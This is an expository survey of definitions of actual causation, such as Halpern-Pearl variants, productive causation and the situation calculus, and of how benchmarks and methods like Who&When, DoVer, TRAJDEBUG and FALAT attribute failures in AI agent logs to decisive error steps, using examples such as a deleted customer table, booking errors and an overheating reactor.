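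Suzy's throw breaks the window through SH (her rock hits). If she had not thrown, the chain would have run through SH and then BH (Billy's rock hits), and BH is not on the original path. Her throw made a difference to how the window broke, so it is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it did not help make BH equal 0.

Under the weaker condition, the choice of email now counts as a cause of the failure. Email leads to the failure through M, while the form would have led to it through U, which isn't on the path through M. Lee and Bareinboim point out that Beckers does not discuss this consequence.

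In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from the view that causal claims are useful for learning and communicating a causal model. An investigator who isn't sure of every detail should also consider simpler models, made by deleting arrows between variables. When an arrow into a variable is deleted, the variable may take any value that the missing input could have given it. A step is a cause if, in some simplified model, the outcome might have been different without it.

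If the arrow from BH to W is deleted, W is 1 when Suzy's stone hits and can be either 0 or 1 when it does not. The window might therefore have survived without her throw, so her throw is a cause. The definition allows only arrows on Billy's route to be deleted, and deleting any of them disconnects his throw from the window, so his throw is not a cause. But Lee and Bareinboim prove that this definition also counts a switch as a cause. If the arrow from U to F is deleted, the report might or might not have arrived had the agent not chosen email.

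### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition combines dependence and production. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, an investigator sets X to an alternative value x′. The investigator may also set other variables, called the witness, but only those that keep their actual values after X changes. The investigator can give these variables new values, which the modified Halpern-Pearl definition forbids. X = x is a cause if some x′ and some witness meet three conditions.

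- Dependence: with X at x′ and the witness in place, Y is no longer y, and no smaller set of these changes can alter Y, whatever values the witness variables take.
- Production: there is a path from X to Y on which every intermediate variable changes value and is itself a cause of Y = y. The witness contains none of these variables.
- Asymmetry: in the situation where X is x′, that value does not itself satisfy both dependence and production for Y = y.

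If X affects Y directly, there are no intermediate variables to check, and production holds automatically.

Setting C, the choice of email, to 0 changes both M and U, so neither can go into the witness. With nothing else to change, F stays at 1, so it does not depend on C, and the choice of email is not a cause.

Setting Suzy's throw to 0 changes SH and BH but not Billy's throw, so his throw can go into the witness. The window survives only if neither of them throws, so both changes are necessary. SH goes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause, so production holds. Asymmetry holds too, because if Suzy had not thrown and Billy had broken the window, her throwing as well could not have saved it, and her not throwing therefore fails dependence. Her throw is thus a cause. Billy's throw fails production, because his stone didn't hit and still would not hit if he had not thrown, which leaves BH at 0,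 so his throw is not a cause.

In this witness Billy doesn't throw, which is more natural than the modified definition's witness, where he throws accurately at an intact window and misses. The restriction also distinguishes dropping the table from bringing the scheduled purge forward, which the modified definition could not do. Dropping the table is a cause, because the data survive only if the agent neither drops the table nor schedules the purge. Bringing the purge forward is not a cause, because never scheduling it would be enough to save the data.

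Asymmetry matters when each route has a condition of its own. Let G and H be 1 if the mail server and the form have size limits, and write

F = (C ∧ G) ∨ (¬C ∧ H)

with all three variables at 1. Changing C does not affect H, so H can go into the witness, and choosing a form without a size limit delivers the report. The choice of email now passes dependence and production. But if the agent had chosen the form, that choice would have passed as well, by comparison with a mail server without a limit. The two options are on a par, so asymmetry clears the choice.

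### Early preemption has the same equations

Lee and Bareinboim compare three kinds of case. The table adds a fourth, early preemption, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not.

| Definition | Late preemption: Suzy's throw | Symmetric overdetermination: each throw | Switch: choice of email | Early preemption: Suzy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common judgement | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
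| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, without times | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, with times | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause only if Billy might have missed |
| Counterfactual NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Nondeterministic | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Productive | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

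The last two columns are hard to separate because the cases can have the same equations. With a variable for Suzy's stone hitting, the equations for early preemption are SH = S, B = ¬S and W = SH ∨ B. The email model has the same equations with different letters. A definition that uses only the equations and actual values has to treat Suzy and the agent alike.

Not everyone accepts these equations. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) reports wide disagreement about how to model the stories, but more or less a consensus about what caused what. Andreas and Günther at first used structure alone to distinguish early preemption from a simple switch. Two of their later definitions need a further condition, about which events are deviant, to give the same verdict on two other models of a switch.

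Beckers and Vennekens think the difference is how reliable the backup is. A boy might well miss a window, but railway tracks seldom fail. They give the example of a fielder who catches a cricket ball heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people do not say that the catch saved the window, because nobody expects a ball to go through a wall. So their definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause if Billy could have missed.

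This explains the intuitions well, but a tiny change in probability can reverse the verdict. An agent's harmful command is not a cause if the agent would certainly have repeated it, but it is a cause if there was a one-in-a-million chance that the agent would not have. Since agents are rarely certain to repeat an action, the definition would usually count such a command as a cause in practice.

Lee and Bareinboim accept that their definition treats early preemption as a switch, and they offer two repairs. One is to record whose stone broke the window. Without Suzy's throw, the value changes from "Suzy" to "Billy", so her throw is a cause. This repair works like recording the address in the blocklist, and it answers a more detailed question than whether the window broke.

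The other repair comes from a legal doctrine, *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. The investigator marks Billy's decision as a voluntary act, cuts the arrows leading into it and fixes it at its actual value. Billy then doesn't throw even if Suzy doesn't, so her throw is a cause. For a single agent, marking every later action in this way is the same as using a frozen continuation. The assassin's first poisoning would then count as a cause even though she would have poisoned the water again, but it is odd to describe her own next decision as an intervention by someone else.

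Adding variables can also change whether Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Let R be 1 if Billy is ready to throw, so that B = R ∧ ¬S and W = S ∨ B. Changing Suzy's throw doesn't affect R, so R can go into the witness, and if she doesn't throw and he isn't ready, the window survives. Her throw now satisfies all three conditions. But if we also add a variable Q for whether her aim is good, then W = (S ∧ Q) ∨ B, and her not throwing satisfies dependence and production too. Her throw then fails asymmetry, so it again doesn't count as a cause. The actual throw is the same in both models, so it is hard to accept that it stops being a cause when we add the possibility that she misses.

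### Which error matters more

Halpern and Pearl defend their verdict on switches by pointing to possible malfunctions. Beckers and Vennekens quote them as saying that flipping the switch is not a cause in ideal conditions, but that causal models are most useful when something might go wrong. If the customer's form sometimes lets large files through, the agent's choice of email did matter. This argument is good only when the size limit is uncertain, which it isn't if the form's documentation states it.

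*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) presents another reason to hold variables fixed, which is to ask about causation given that certain features of a situation stay the same. In one of its examples, gender affects both salary and reliability, which in turn affect whether someone repays a loan. Holding reliability fixed lets one ask how gender affects repayment through salary alone. Similarly, holding U fixed shows that the agent's choice influenced the outcome through the mail server, even if the choice did not affect whether the report arrived.

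The modified definition is also still in use. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopt it. The second paper's synthetic tests concentrate on preemption and overdetermination, which the definition handles well, and such tests would not reveal its trouble with switches.

On small models, productive actual causation is faster to check than the three older definitions. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm had a median running time of under a second on random models of 20 variables, each with at most three direct causes. The programs for the older definitions exceeded the ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. But the algorithm tests only one variable at a time, and Lee and Bareinboim leave joint causes to future work.

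In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer doubts that a single definition can serve every purpose. He distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causes, partly because the distinction helps people decide what to do. The choice of email looks like a path-changing cause, and a developer would learn more from a label of that kind than from "cause" or "not a cause".

Whether blaming too many steps or too few is the more serious error for an agent's maintainers depends on the task. Trajectories contain many choices where either tool or plan would have failed, and a definition that counts every such choice as a cause produces a long list of steps whose correction would not have prevented the failure. Maintainers who want to repair the agent are right to leave these steps out. In an incident report, however, it is much worse to omit the command that deleted the customer table because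 the agent would have issued it again one step later than to include a harmless choice between email and a form.

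## A reactor log: finding the action that achieved the outcome

A log records the order of events, which the equations for Suzy and Billy could represent only with extra variables. Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, see no good reason to discard that order, and their definition of a cause starts from it. The situation calculus is a logical language for sequences of actions. A situation is the history of actions up to some point, and in the initial situation no action has happened yet. Each action has a rule for when it is possible, and each property that can change has a rule for which actions make it true and which make it false.

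With these rules and a log, an investigator can work out whether a property held after each entry. The effect is a property that was false at the start of the log and true at the end. Its primary cause is the action that changed it from false to true, after which it stayed true. Batusov and Soutchanski call this an achievement cause.

Khan and Soutchanski, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, apply the idea to a car that two hackers attack.

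| Entry | Action | Is the car hacked afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacker A breaks in through the car's data connection | Yes |
| 2 | The owner regains control | No |
| 3 | The owner installs a security patch | No |
| 4 | The owner drives to another intersection | No |
| 5 | Hacker B, who is waiting there, intercepts the key-fob signal and breaks in | Yes |
| 6 | The hackers erase the patch | Yes |
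| 7 | Hacker A breaks in again | Yes |

The primary cause of the car's being hacked is entry 5. The owner undid the first attack, and the last one changed nothing.

Entry 5 also passes the but-for test here, because without it nobody could have erased the patch, and the patch would have kept hacker A out. If the owner had never installed the patch, entry 5 would fail the test, because hacker A's second attack would have worked even without entry 5. Entry 5 is the primary cause in both versions. The definition depends on the car's state just before entry 5, so later attacks cannot affect the answer.

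An effect may switch from false to true several times, but only one of those switches is the last. The log's actions occur one after another, so exactly one action made that last switch, and there is never more than one primary cause. When two errors would each have been enough, the earlier one ranks first because it has already made the effect true when the later one occurs.

For the deleted customer table, this gives the answer most people want. The drop at 15:00 is the primary cause of the missing data, and the purge at 18:00 changes nothing. We can reach this answer without imagining a purge that skips a table on its list. If an administrator restores the table at 16:00, the purge becomes the primary cause.

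Nobody has to choose a continuation either. Batusov and Soutchanski discuss an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while a backup assassin stands ready to do it instead. They count the poisoning as a cause no matter how reliable the backup is, because the backup did nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent's harmful command is a cause even if the agent would certainly have repeated it one step later.

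### Actions that made the cause possible

The primary cause may have been impossible at first, or may have worked only under certain conditions. Batusov and Soutchanski therefore ask what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and have its effect. They search the earlier part of the log for the primary cause of that condition, and repeat the search until they find no more actions. The actions they find this way are indirect causes. For example, Hacker B could break in only if the car was at his intersection, so the drive at entry 4 is an indirect cause.

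Working backward like this is fast. Khan and Soutchanski's program took less than 0.02 seconds per query on the car and on a problem with about 20 blocks.

The results are not always useful for repair, however. In an example from *Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021), a robot drops a block, quenches it (cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile), quenches a second block, then picks up the first block and drops it again. This time it breaks. The second drop is the primary cause, and the pickup and the first quenching are indirect causes. The first drop is also an indirect cause, because the robot could pick up the block only with an empty gripper. Yet without the first drop, the robot would still have been holding the block at the end, and the last drop would have broken it anyway.

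*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) gives a similar example that is harder to accept. A reactor's cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The repair counts as an indirect cause of the system being out of order, since only a working system can fail. Likewise, if an agent fixed a configuration file and later broke it again, the fix would count among the causes of the broken file. The list of causes is a fair account of how the file came to be broken, but it is not a list of the agent's mistakes.

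The causes also depend on facts that a log may leave out. If the robot's block was fragile from the start, the first drop broke it and is the only cause, although the log has the same five entries. Khan and Lespérance show that a later inspection can sometimes identify the cause. In their example, the robot knows that all the glass blocks, and no others, were fragile at the start, so it can work out which drop broke the block by testing whether it is glass. For an agent, a copy of the environment from before the first step would serve the same purpose.

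Batusov and Soutchanski use indirect causes to distinguish early preemption from a switch, which productive actual causation could not do on the simplest equations. They work backward from the train's arrival to the moment before it reaches the first junction. At that point, the train must end up on either the left or the right track to arrive, and it will do so whatever the position of the switch. No action had to bring that condition about, so flipping the switch is not a cause. Poisoning the coffee is a cause, because the victim could die on drinking it only if someone had put poison in it.

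The modeller's choice of rules can still affect which acts count as causes. Suppose the rule for drinking said that the victim dies if the coffee contains poison *or* a backup is ready to add some. The condition would then hold from the beginning, and the assassin's act would no longer count as a cause. That rule describes the story less well, but the language allows it.

### A violated constraint and a failed grade

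Choosing the effect matters more. The two booking errors, the non-refundable fare for the wrong month at step 4 and the over-budget hotel at step 11, are an example.

| Effect | Primary cause | Indirect causes | Error left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint is violated | Step 4 | None | Step 11 |
| The trip is over budget | Step 11 | None | Step 4 |
| The task is graded as failed (one violation is enough) | The grading | Step 4 | Step 11 |
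| The task is graded as failed (only if both are violated) | The grading | Steps 4 and 11 | None |

If the effect is a violated constraint, step 4 achieves it immediately. If the effect is a failing grade, none of the agent's steps achieves it, because the grade doesn't exist until the script has run. The agent's errors can then be at most indirect causes. The script could fail the trip only if some constraint had been violated, and step 4 had already violated one, so step 11 is again not a cause. Batusov and Soutchanski reach the same result for a forest fire that either a match or lightning could have started. When the match comes first, the match and the outbreak of the fire are causes, but the lightning is not.

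They acknowledge that this may look like a limitation, but reply that one can consider every order of events that fits the story. If the lightning comes first, it is a cause and the match is not. They also translate structural equations into the situation calculus and prove that an event is part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition exactly when it appears among the achievement causes for at least one order of working out the variables. The two bookings therefore have equal status if one ignores which came first. An agent's log has only one order, though, so someone who uses it has to accept that step 11 won't be listed as a cause.

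Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, keep the situation calculus but bring back the but-for test. They define the cause as the shortest opening stretch of the log such that the effect holds from the end of the stretch onward, and the remaining actions would not produce the effect by themselves, with any that have become impossible skipped. The stretch must reach step 11 for the bookings, because the hotel alone would break the budget, so it contains both errors and every harmless step before and between them. The stretch for the purge runs to step 9 and includes step 3, which deleted nothing. Liu and Belle concede that ignoring the order of competing events may seem counterintuitive.

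Ranking by time also goes wrong when the agent corrects one of its errors. Suppose the airline does allow changes, and at step 14 the agent exchanges the June fare for one in May at no extra cost, leaving only the budget violation. "A constraint is violated" has been true continuously since step 4, so ranking by time still makes step 4 the primary cause. Under the but-for test, the cause is the hotel booking, which is clearly right because the trip would have ended with no violation without the hotel, but would still have been over budget without the wrong month.

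This case contradicts a theorem of Khan and Soutchanski that any action the effect depends on is an achievement cause. Their proof sketch covers actions that help to bring the effect about, but not an action that maintains it after something else has achieved it. Batusov and Soutchanski call such an action a maintenance cause, but treat it separately. They also accept a similar verdict in an example where a robot moves a block from the table onto a second block and then onto a third. They call the first move the cause of the block's being on top of something, although the second move put it where it is.

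The practical answer is to ask about each constraint separately. Step 11 is the primary cause of the trip being over budget, whatever happens to the fare.

The effect must also have been false at first. In the example of the report that was too large to email, "the customer does not have the report" was true before the agent did anything, so it has no achievement cause, but "a server has rejected the report" does. In many agent failures, something never gets done. For those, an investigator has to find an event to ask about or use another method.

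### Two faults in a reactor

So far, each effect has appeared at the moment of some action. Khan and colleagues extend the definition to effects that build up over time, using a simplified nuclear reactor as the example. Its core heats up by 35 degrees per second if only the pipe has ruptured, by 55 if only the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. The question is what caused the core to reach 1,000 degrees.

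| Time | Event | Core temperature | Heating afterward, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | −50 | 0 |
| 5 s | The pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 s | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 s | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 s | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The core reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 s, when no action occurs, so Khan and colleagues find the cause in stages. They first find the stretch of the log in which the core passed the threshold for good, here the one between the measurement and the repair. Then they identify the condition that governed the heating during that stretch, here the presence of both faults. Finally, they identify the primary cause as the action that made this condition true for good, the failure of the cooling system at 15 s. This cause is again unique because only one heating condition can hold at a time.

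The measurement was the last action before the core reached the threshold, but it did not affect the heating. The rupture did, but it is not the primary cause because by itself it produced only the slower heating, which was no longer the governing condition at 22 s.

There is no redundancy in this log. At 26 s the core would have been at 685 degrees with the rupture alone and at 555 with the cooling failure alone, so both faults pass the but-for test. A small adaptation of the example changes that. Leave out the pipe repair, and check the temperature at 40 s. The core still reaches the threshold at 22 s, and now each fault would have got it there by the time of the check:

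- rupture alone: 5 + 1,050/35 = 35 s
- cooling failure alone: 15 + 1,050/55 ≈ 34.1 s

Neither fault passes the but-for test at 40 s. The time of the check decides which faults pass.

| Time of the check | Does the rupture pass? | Does the cooling failure pass? | Primary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 22 s to about 34.1 s | Yes | Yes | Cooling failure |
| From about 34.1 s to 35 s | No | Yes | Cooling failure |
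| From 35 s on | No | No | Cooling failure |

If R and C stand for the two faults, overheating is F = R ∧ C when checked at 30 s and F = R ∨ C when checked at 40 s. The faults happened the same way in both cases, and the primary cause is the same because it depends only on how the core actually reached 1,000 degrees. An agent that started two processes, each slowly filling the same disk, would leave a log with this structure.

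Under the definition, the primary cause was the earlier of two sufficient errors in the booking example, but here it is the later one. Booking the wrong month violated a constraint immediately, whereas the rupture needed 30 seconds to overheat the core, and the cooling system failed ten seconds into that period. If the cooling system had failed at 36 s, the rupture would have been the primary cause.

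### A but-for test with empty actions

Khan and colleagues want to connect their definition to the idea that an effect depends on its cause. The ordinary but-for test fails when there is a backup, so they modify it as follows.

1. Replace the primary cause with an empty action, which is always possible and has no effect.
2. If the effect still has a primary cause in the changed log, replace that too. Khan and colleagues call it a preempted contributor.
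3. Repeat until the effect has no primary cause.

They call the result the defused situation. Their theorem states that if a primary cause exists and no heating condition held at the start, then in the defused situation either the effect is absent or the log contains an impossible action. The theorem excludes heating conditions at the start because a cooling system that was already broken when the log began could overheat the core by itself, leaving no action to replace.

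In the original log, replacing the cooling failure is enough. The core is then at 685 degrees at 26 s, with the rupture still in the log. In the version without the repair, the rupture still takes the core past 1,000 degrees at 35 s after the cooling failure is replaced. The rupture becomes the new primary cause and must be replaced too, after which the core stays at −50 degrees. In this version, the preempted contributor (the rupture) came before the original primary cause (the cooling failure), which, as Khan and colleagues point out, cannot happen when effects are immediate.

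The test is a weak check on the definition because the definition determines what gets removed. Someone who suspected the rupture could start by removing the rupture instead. The cooling failure would still overheat the core by 40 s, the second replacement would remove that failure, and the procedure would end with the same harmless log. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is not a proof of correctness, since it would also hold for a definition that always named the last non-empty action. In their log, that action is the repair of the pipe, which happened four seconds after the core reached the threshold.

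The test is even easier to pass because its condition is also met when a later action becomes impossible. If the rupture in the original log is replaced, the later repair is performed on an intact pipe, which the rules forbid. That alone would meet the theorem's condition, whatever the temperature. Khan and Soutchanski noticed this problem in their earlier work on discrete effects, where they also removed any later action that had become impossible.

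### The rupture's share

"Preempted contributor" is an odd name for the rupture. The purge deleted nothing, but the rupture had been heating the core for ten seconds before the cooling system failed, and it went on doing so afterward. By 22 s the core had gained 1,050 degrees. The rupture alone would have added 595 by then, and the cooling failure alone 385. Averaging over the two orders in which one can add the faults, as the Shapley value does, gives

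rupture: ½ (595 + 1,050 − 385) = 630

cooling failure: ½ (385 + 1,050 − 595) = 420

So the rupture is responsible for 60% of the heating by this measure, and the definition picks out the other fault.

The gap can be much wider. If the cooling system had failed at 34.9 s, the rupture would already have brought the core to 996.5 degrees. The cooling failure would have made the core reach 1,000 degrees less than a tenth of a second sooner, but it would still be the primary cause, because both faults would have been present when the core reached that temperature.

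Including indirect causes would help somewhat. The condition "both faults are present" requires a ruptured pipe, so the rupture is an indirect cause of that condition under Khan and Lespérance's rule. But Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes of gradual effects, and effects that combine several conditions, to future work. Listing the rupture as an indirect cause would also not show that it supplied more than half of the heat.

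The omission can lead an engineer to fix too little. With a check at 26 s, preventing the cooling failure would have been enough. But if the pipe were not repaired and the check came at 40 s, an engineer who prevented only the primary cause would find the core at 1,175 degrees.

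## Benchmark logs labelled with the first decisive error

Khan and colleagues could work out what overheated the reactor because they had written a rule for every action and every rate of heating. A language-model agent's log has no such rules, so usually a person or another model reads it and picks a step to blame. Researchers test these readers on benchmarks, which are collections of failed logs already labelled with the first decisive error.

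The Who&When benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. One agent acts at each step, and the tasks are mostly questions that need web research. Software assembled most of the systems, and their 126 logs have between 5 and 10 steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps. The benchmark marks one agent and one step in each log.

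### Correcting one mistake and everything after it

A mistake in Who&When is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i acted wrongly at step t. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistake, replace the action at t with a correct one and keep the earlier steps as they were. The later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If τ′ is the resulting trajectory, the mistake is decisive when

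Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Several mistakes may pass this test. If C(τ) is the set of all that do, the benchmark marks the earliest:

arg min t, over all (i, t) in C(τ)

With a single agent, only t matters. In a failure with two sufficient errors, the result depends on the continuation.

| Case | Decisive errors, later actions frozen | Decisive errors, later actions ideal | Step the rule names with ideal actions |
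|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled purge, then a drop | None | Steps 3 and 9 | Step 3 |
| Wrong month, then an over-budget hotel | None | Step 4 | Step 4 |

With frozen actions, C(τ) is empty in both cases, as it was for the customs form with two bad entries. With ideal actions, correcting the purge at step 3 saves the customer table, because an ideal agent wouldn't then drop it at step 9. Correcting step 9 also saves it, because an ideal agent would use the three hours before 18:00 to cancel the purge. Both steps are decisive, so step 3 is labelled under the earliest-error rule, even though it deleted nothing. If the agent had no way to cancel a scheduled purge, step 3 would be the only decisive error.

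In the booking example, step 4 is decisive because an ideal agent that had bought the May fare would also have chosen a cheaper hotel. Step 11 is not decisive, because the agent had already paid for a June fare that it could not return.

### A harmless slip at step 2

Suppose the booking agent had also searched for fares from the wrong airport at step 2, then noticed the mistake and repeated the search correctly at step 3. The mistake did no damage. But if we correct it and make every later action correct as well, the agent buys the May fare, picks an affordable hotel and succeeds. The mistake is therefore decisive under the formula, and because it comes first, it is the step to mark.

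Read literally, the definition counts a mistake as decisive whenever success was still possible just before it. It blames that mistake for the failure even though correcting the later steps is what produces success. If the task was achievable from the start and no step that wasn't a mistake ruled out success, the definition picks out the first mistake.

Zhang and colleagues can hardly have meant this, since they write that not all mistakes in a trajectory lead to its failure. On a narrower reading, later actions change only where the correction affects them. Correcting the airport then leaves the wrong month and the hotel in place, so the slip is not decisive. But correcting the month also leaves the hotel in place, so the run has no decisive error. Step 4 is decisive only if the continuation also repairs unrelated later mistakes, and then the slip at step 2 is decisive too.

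Marking the latest decisive error would help in these examples. It gives step 4 for the bookings, with or without the slip, and step 9 for the purge if the agent could have cancelled it. But this method picks the wrong step when the failure can be repaired until the end. Suppose an agent leaves a test address in a blocklist and then mistypes an unrelated search. Correcting the search and everything after it would include clearing the blocklist, so the typing error becomes the latest decisive error.

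The annotators worked from simpler instructions, which *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints. They first chose the one agent directly responsible for the failure. If several agents had made mistakes, they chose the one whose mistake was most serious. They then marked that agent's first mistake. They were told not to be too strict, and to choose an agent that made a mistake over one that only took redundant steps. They were not asked to imagine a corrected run.

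This makes annotators less likely to mark one agent's trivial slip over another's serious error. It also means the step they mark may not be the earliest decisive error. If one agent had booked the flight and another the hotel, the label would depend on which mistake the annotators thought worse. With only one agent, the instructions amount to marking its first mistake, which could again be the harmless search.

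One of the benchmark's own logs is labelled with the more severe error rather than the earlier one. According to the notes of Ma and colleagues, an agent failed to unzip a file as instructed at step 24, and at step 51 the system tried a new approach with faulty code, which produced the wrong answer. The label is step 51. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe another log, in which one agent repeatedly failed to find bottle prices on Wikipedia and a second agent then used an assumed price. They place the earliest decisive error at the assumption. If the failed searches were mistakes, the formula applied literally would have selected the first of them.

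### How certain the labels are

Three experts in AI agents labelled the logs, which took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per log. They divided the logs equally and labelled their shares alone, each flagging between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the flagged labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. Zhang and colleagues explain that several agents often make mistakes in the same log, and that judging which mistake is the most severe can be subjective.

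Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the hand-designed system's logs and found the label uncertain in 14. Their reasons overlap:

- in nine logs, the system made several attempts at the task, and different attempts had their own errors;
- in five, it was unclear whether to blame the agent giving an instruction or the one carrying it out;
- in seven, they could find no clear error at the marked step.

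In one of the nine, the system had to find a particular entry in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. It scrolled through the archive, tried a calendar, scrolled again, and finally tried to guess the page's address. The last attempt ended when a content filter blocked a call to the language model. The labelled error is step 32, in the first attempt, when the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom as instructed.

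Repeated attempts are different from the purge and the bookings. Let T₁ to T₄ be 1 if the corresponding attempt fails. The task fails only if they all do, so

F = T₁ ∧ T₂ ∧ T₃ ∧ T₄

Any one successful attempt would have been enough, so each attempt's failure is a but-for cause. This leaves the annotator with too many decisive errors, and marking the earliest is a reasonable way to choose among them. The same log can also contain redundant errors, because a single attempt may include two errors, either of which would have made it fail.

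Models appear to do worse when the label is uncertain. On the 15 logs with certain labels, GPT-4o named the marked step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. On the 14 with uncertain labels, the figures were 24% and 7%. The samples are small, and some of the certain logs may be easy for another reason. In five of them, the notes identify the marked step only as the point where the content filter stopped the run, which is easy to find but hardly an agent's mistake.

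### Testing a suspected step by editing it

Ma and colleagues argue that a faulty step picked from a log is only a hypothesis, which their system, DoVer, tests. DoVer divides a log into attempts and asks a language model for the likely faulty step in each. It then keeps everything before that step, rewrites the plan or an instruction there, and lets the agents continue. It runs each edit three times. The agents can make their other mistakes again in each run.

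| Set of failed tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% |
| School mathematics problems | 198 | 49.0% |

The percentages are shares of reruns, so they don't give the share of failed tasks that DoVer repaired. A task with four attempts could receive four edits and twelve reruns.

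DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. In the NASA example, an edit to the first attempt made the task succeed by telling the browsing agent to search the archive by date and keyword. For the GAIA questions in Who&When, 16 of the 99 hypotheses were validated and 21 refuted. Another 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instruction. For example, one edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it could only scroll one screen at a time.

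A successful rerun is better evidence than a reader's opinion, but it doesn't prove that the marked step was at fault. The model that writes the edit sees the correct answer to the task, so an edit may help by adding information as well as by removing an error. Ma and colleagues also report no comparison with unedited reruns from the same point, some of which might have succeeded by chance.

A failed rerun is harder to interpret when the trajectory contains two errors that are each enough to cause failure. Suppose DoVer corrects the month at step 4 and the agent books the same expensive hotel again. The task still fails, so DoVer may count the hypothesis about step 4 as refuted, even though any successful repair must change that step. The but-for test has the same weakness. DoVer partly addresses this by also measuring progress against up to five milestones taken from a human solution. If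 one milestone were a fare in the right month, the hypothesis would count as partially validated. Correcting only the purge at step 3 would show no such progress, because the table would still be gone.

### Several errors in the same log

Most failed logs contain more than one mistake. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed trajectories from Who&When and a second benchmark. The annotators found 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per trajectory. The benchmarks had labelled one of these errors in each trajectory. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, 22 remained but affected nothing, and 104 persisted until the final outcome.

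That is about two persistent errors per trajectory in addition to the labelled one. Some probably result from the labelled error and would disappear with it, and others may have been too minor to cause a failure alone. The count therefore doesn't show how often failures are overdetermined, but a log with only one persistent error clearly isn't typical.

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, allow for several errors by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the expected output, with later steps free to adapt. For the bookings, this set is {4, 11} if the agent adapts to the May fare but still picks the expensive hotel, and {4} if it adapts perfectly. In a case like the first, their definition gives a minimal repair set, while the earliest-error rule gives nothing. But their experiments focus on single steps, to match the labels in Who&When.

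The FALAT method uses a language model to classify how pairs of suspicious steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, repeat it, have nothing to do with it or introduce a new error. FALAT also labels a step a dead end if neither later reasoning nor the final answer uses its output. It discards dead ends and errors that a later step corrected, ranks the rest and keeps up to three. It then uses the model to assess whether correcting each of these would have been enough, and picks the earliest that passes.

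Discarding dead ends is promising for late preemption. If the log records that the purge removed no rows, FALAT could discard step 3 and keep step 9. But step 9 must still pass the sufficiency check with the purge scheduled, and it passes only if the model's prediction assumes that the agent would have cancelled the purge. Otherwise, FALAT rejects step 9 because of what the purge would have done, even though it discarded step 3 because the purge removed nothing. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be less precise when several errors interact.

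TRAJDEBUG tracks each error through the rest of the log. It first requires two quotations, one of the erroneous statement or action and one of what that contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result. It then checks whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error affected the outcome.

| | Left a mark on the ending | Left no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Kept as a candidate if the repair used up more than half the trajectory | Discarded |
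| Not resolved | Kept as a candidate | Discarded |

This removes the harmless airport search, which the agent repaired in one step. Both booking errors remain candidates because neither was resolved and both are visible in the final trip. Qi and colleagues reject simply picking the earliest candidate, because the order of errors doesn't determine responsibility. An early error that wasted half the run matters only if the agent would otherwise have had time to avoid the later one. A language model makes the final choice, although the labels it has to match still mark the earliest decisive error.

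TRAJDEBUG is likely to mishandle the purge example at an earlier stage, when it groups errors that contradict the same thing and treats them as one error that began with the first of them. Steps 3 and 9 both contradict the fact that the customer table is in use, so they could become a single error starting at step 3. TRAJDEBUG would then never determine which step deleted the table.

According to Qi and colleagues, AgentRx, another method from 2026, flags every step that violates an explicit requirement of the task or of a tool's format, then uses a language model to choose which of these steps is critical. It would flag both the wrong month and the excessive spending, and the choice between them would again depend on the model's judgement.

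In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that correcting one step must be enough to prevent the failure. They label every step that was wrong given what came before, stayed uncorrected and contributed to the failure. They do this because errors often compound, and because annotators have neither a perfect replacement action nor a way to rerun the log from the corrected step. Their 88 labelled failures contain 1.56 such steps on average, and one has 12.

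Under this definition both booking errors belong in the label, which seems right. It is less clear whether the purge does. Step 3 was wrong and the agent never corrected it, but the theories of causation disagree about whether it contributed. Labelling a set of steps avoids an arbitrary choice between two errors that both took effect, but annotators still need a rule for an error that never took effect.

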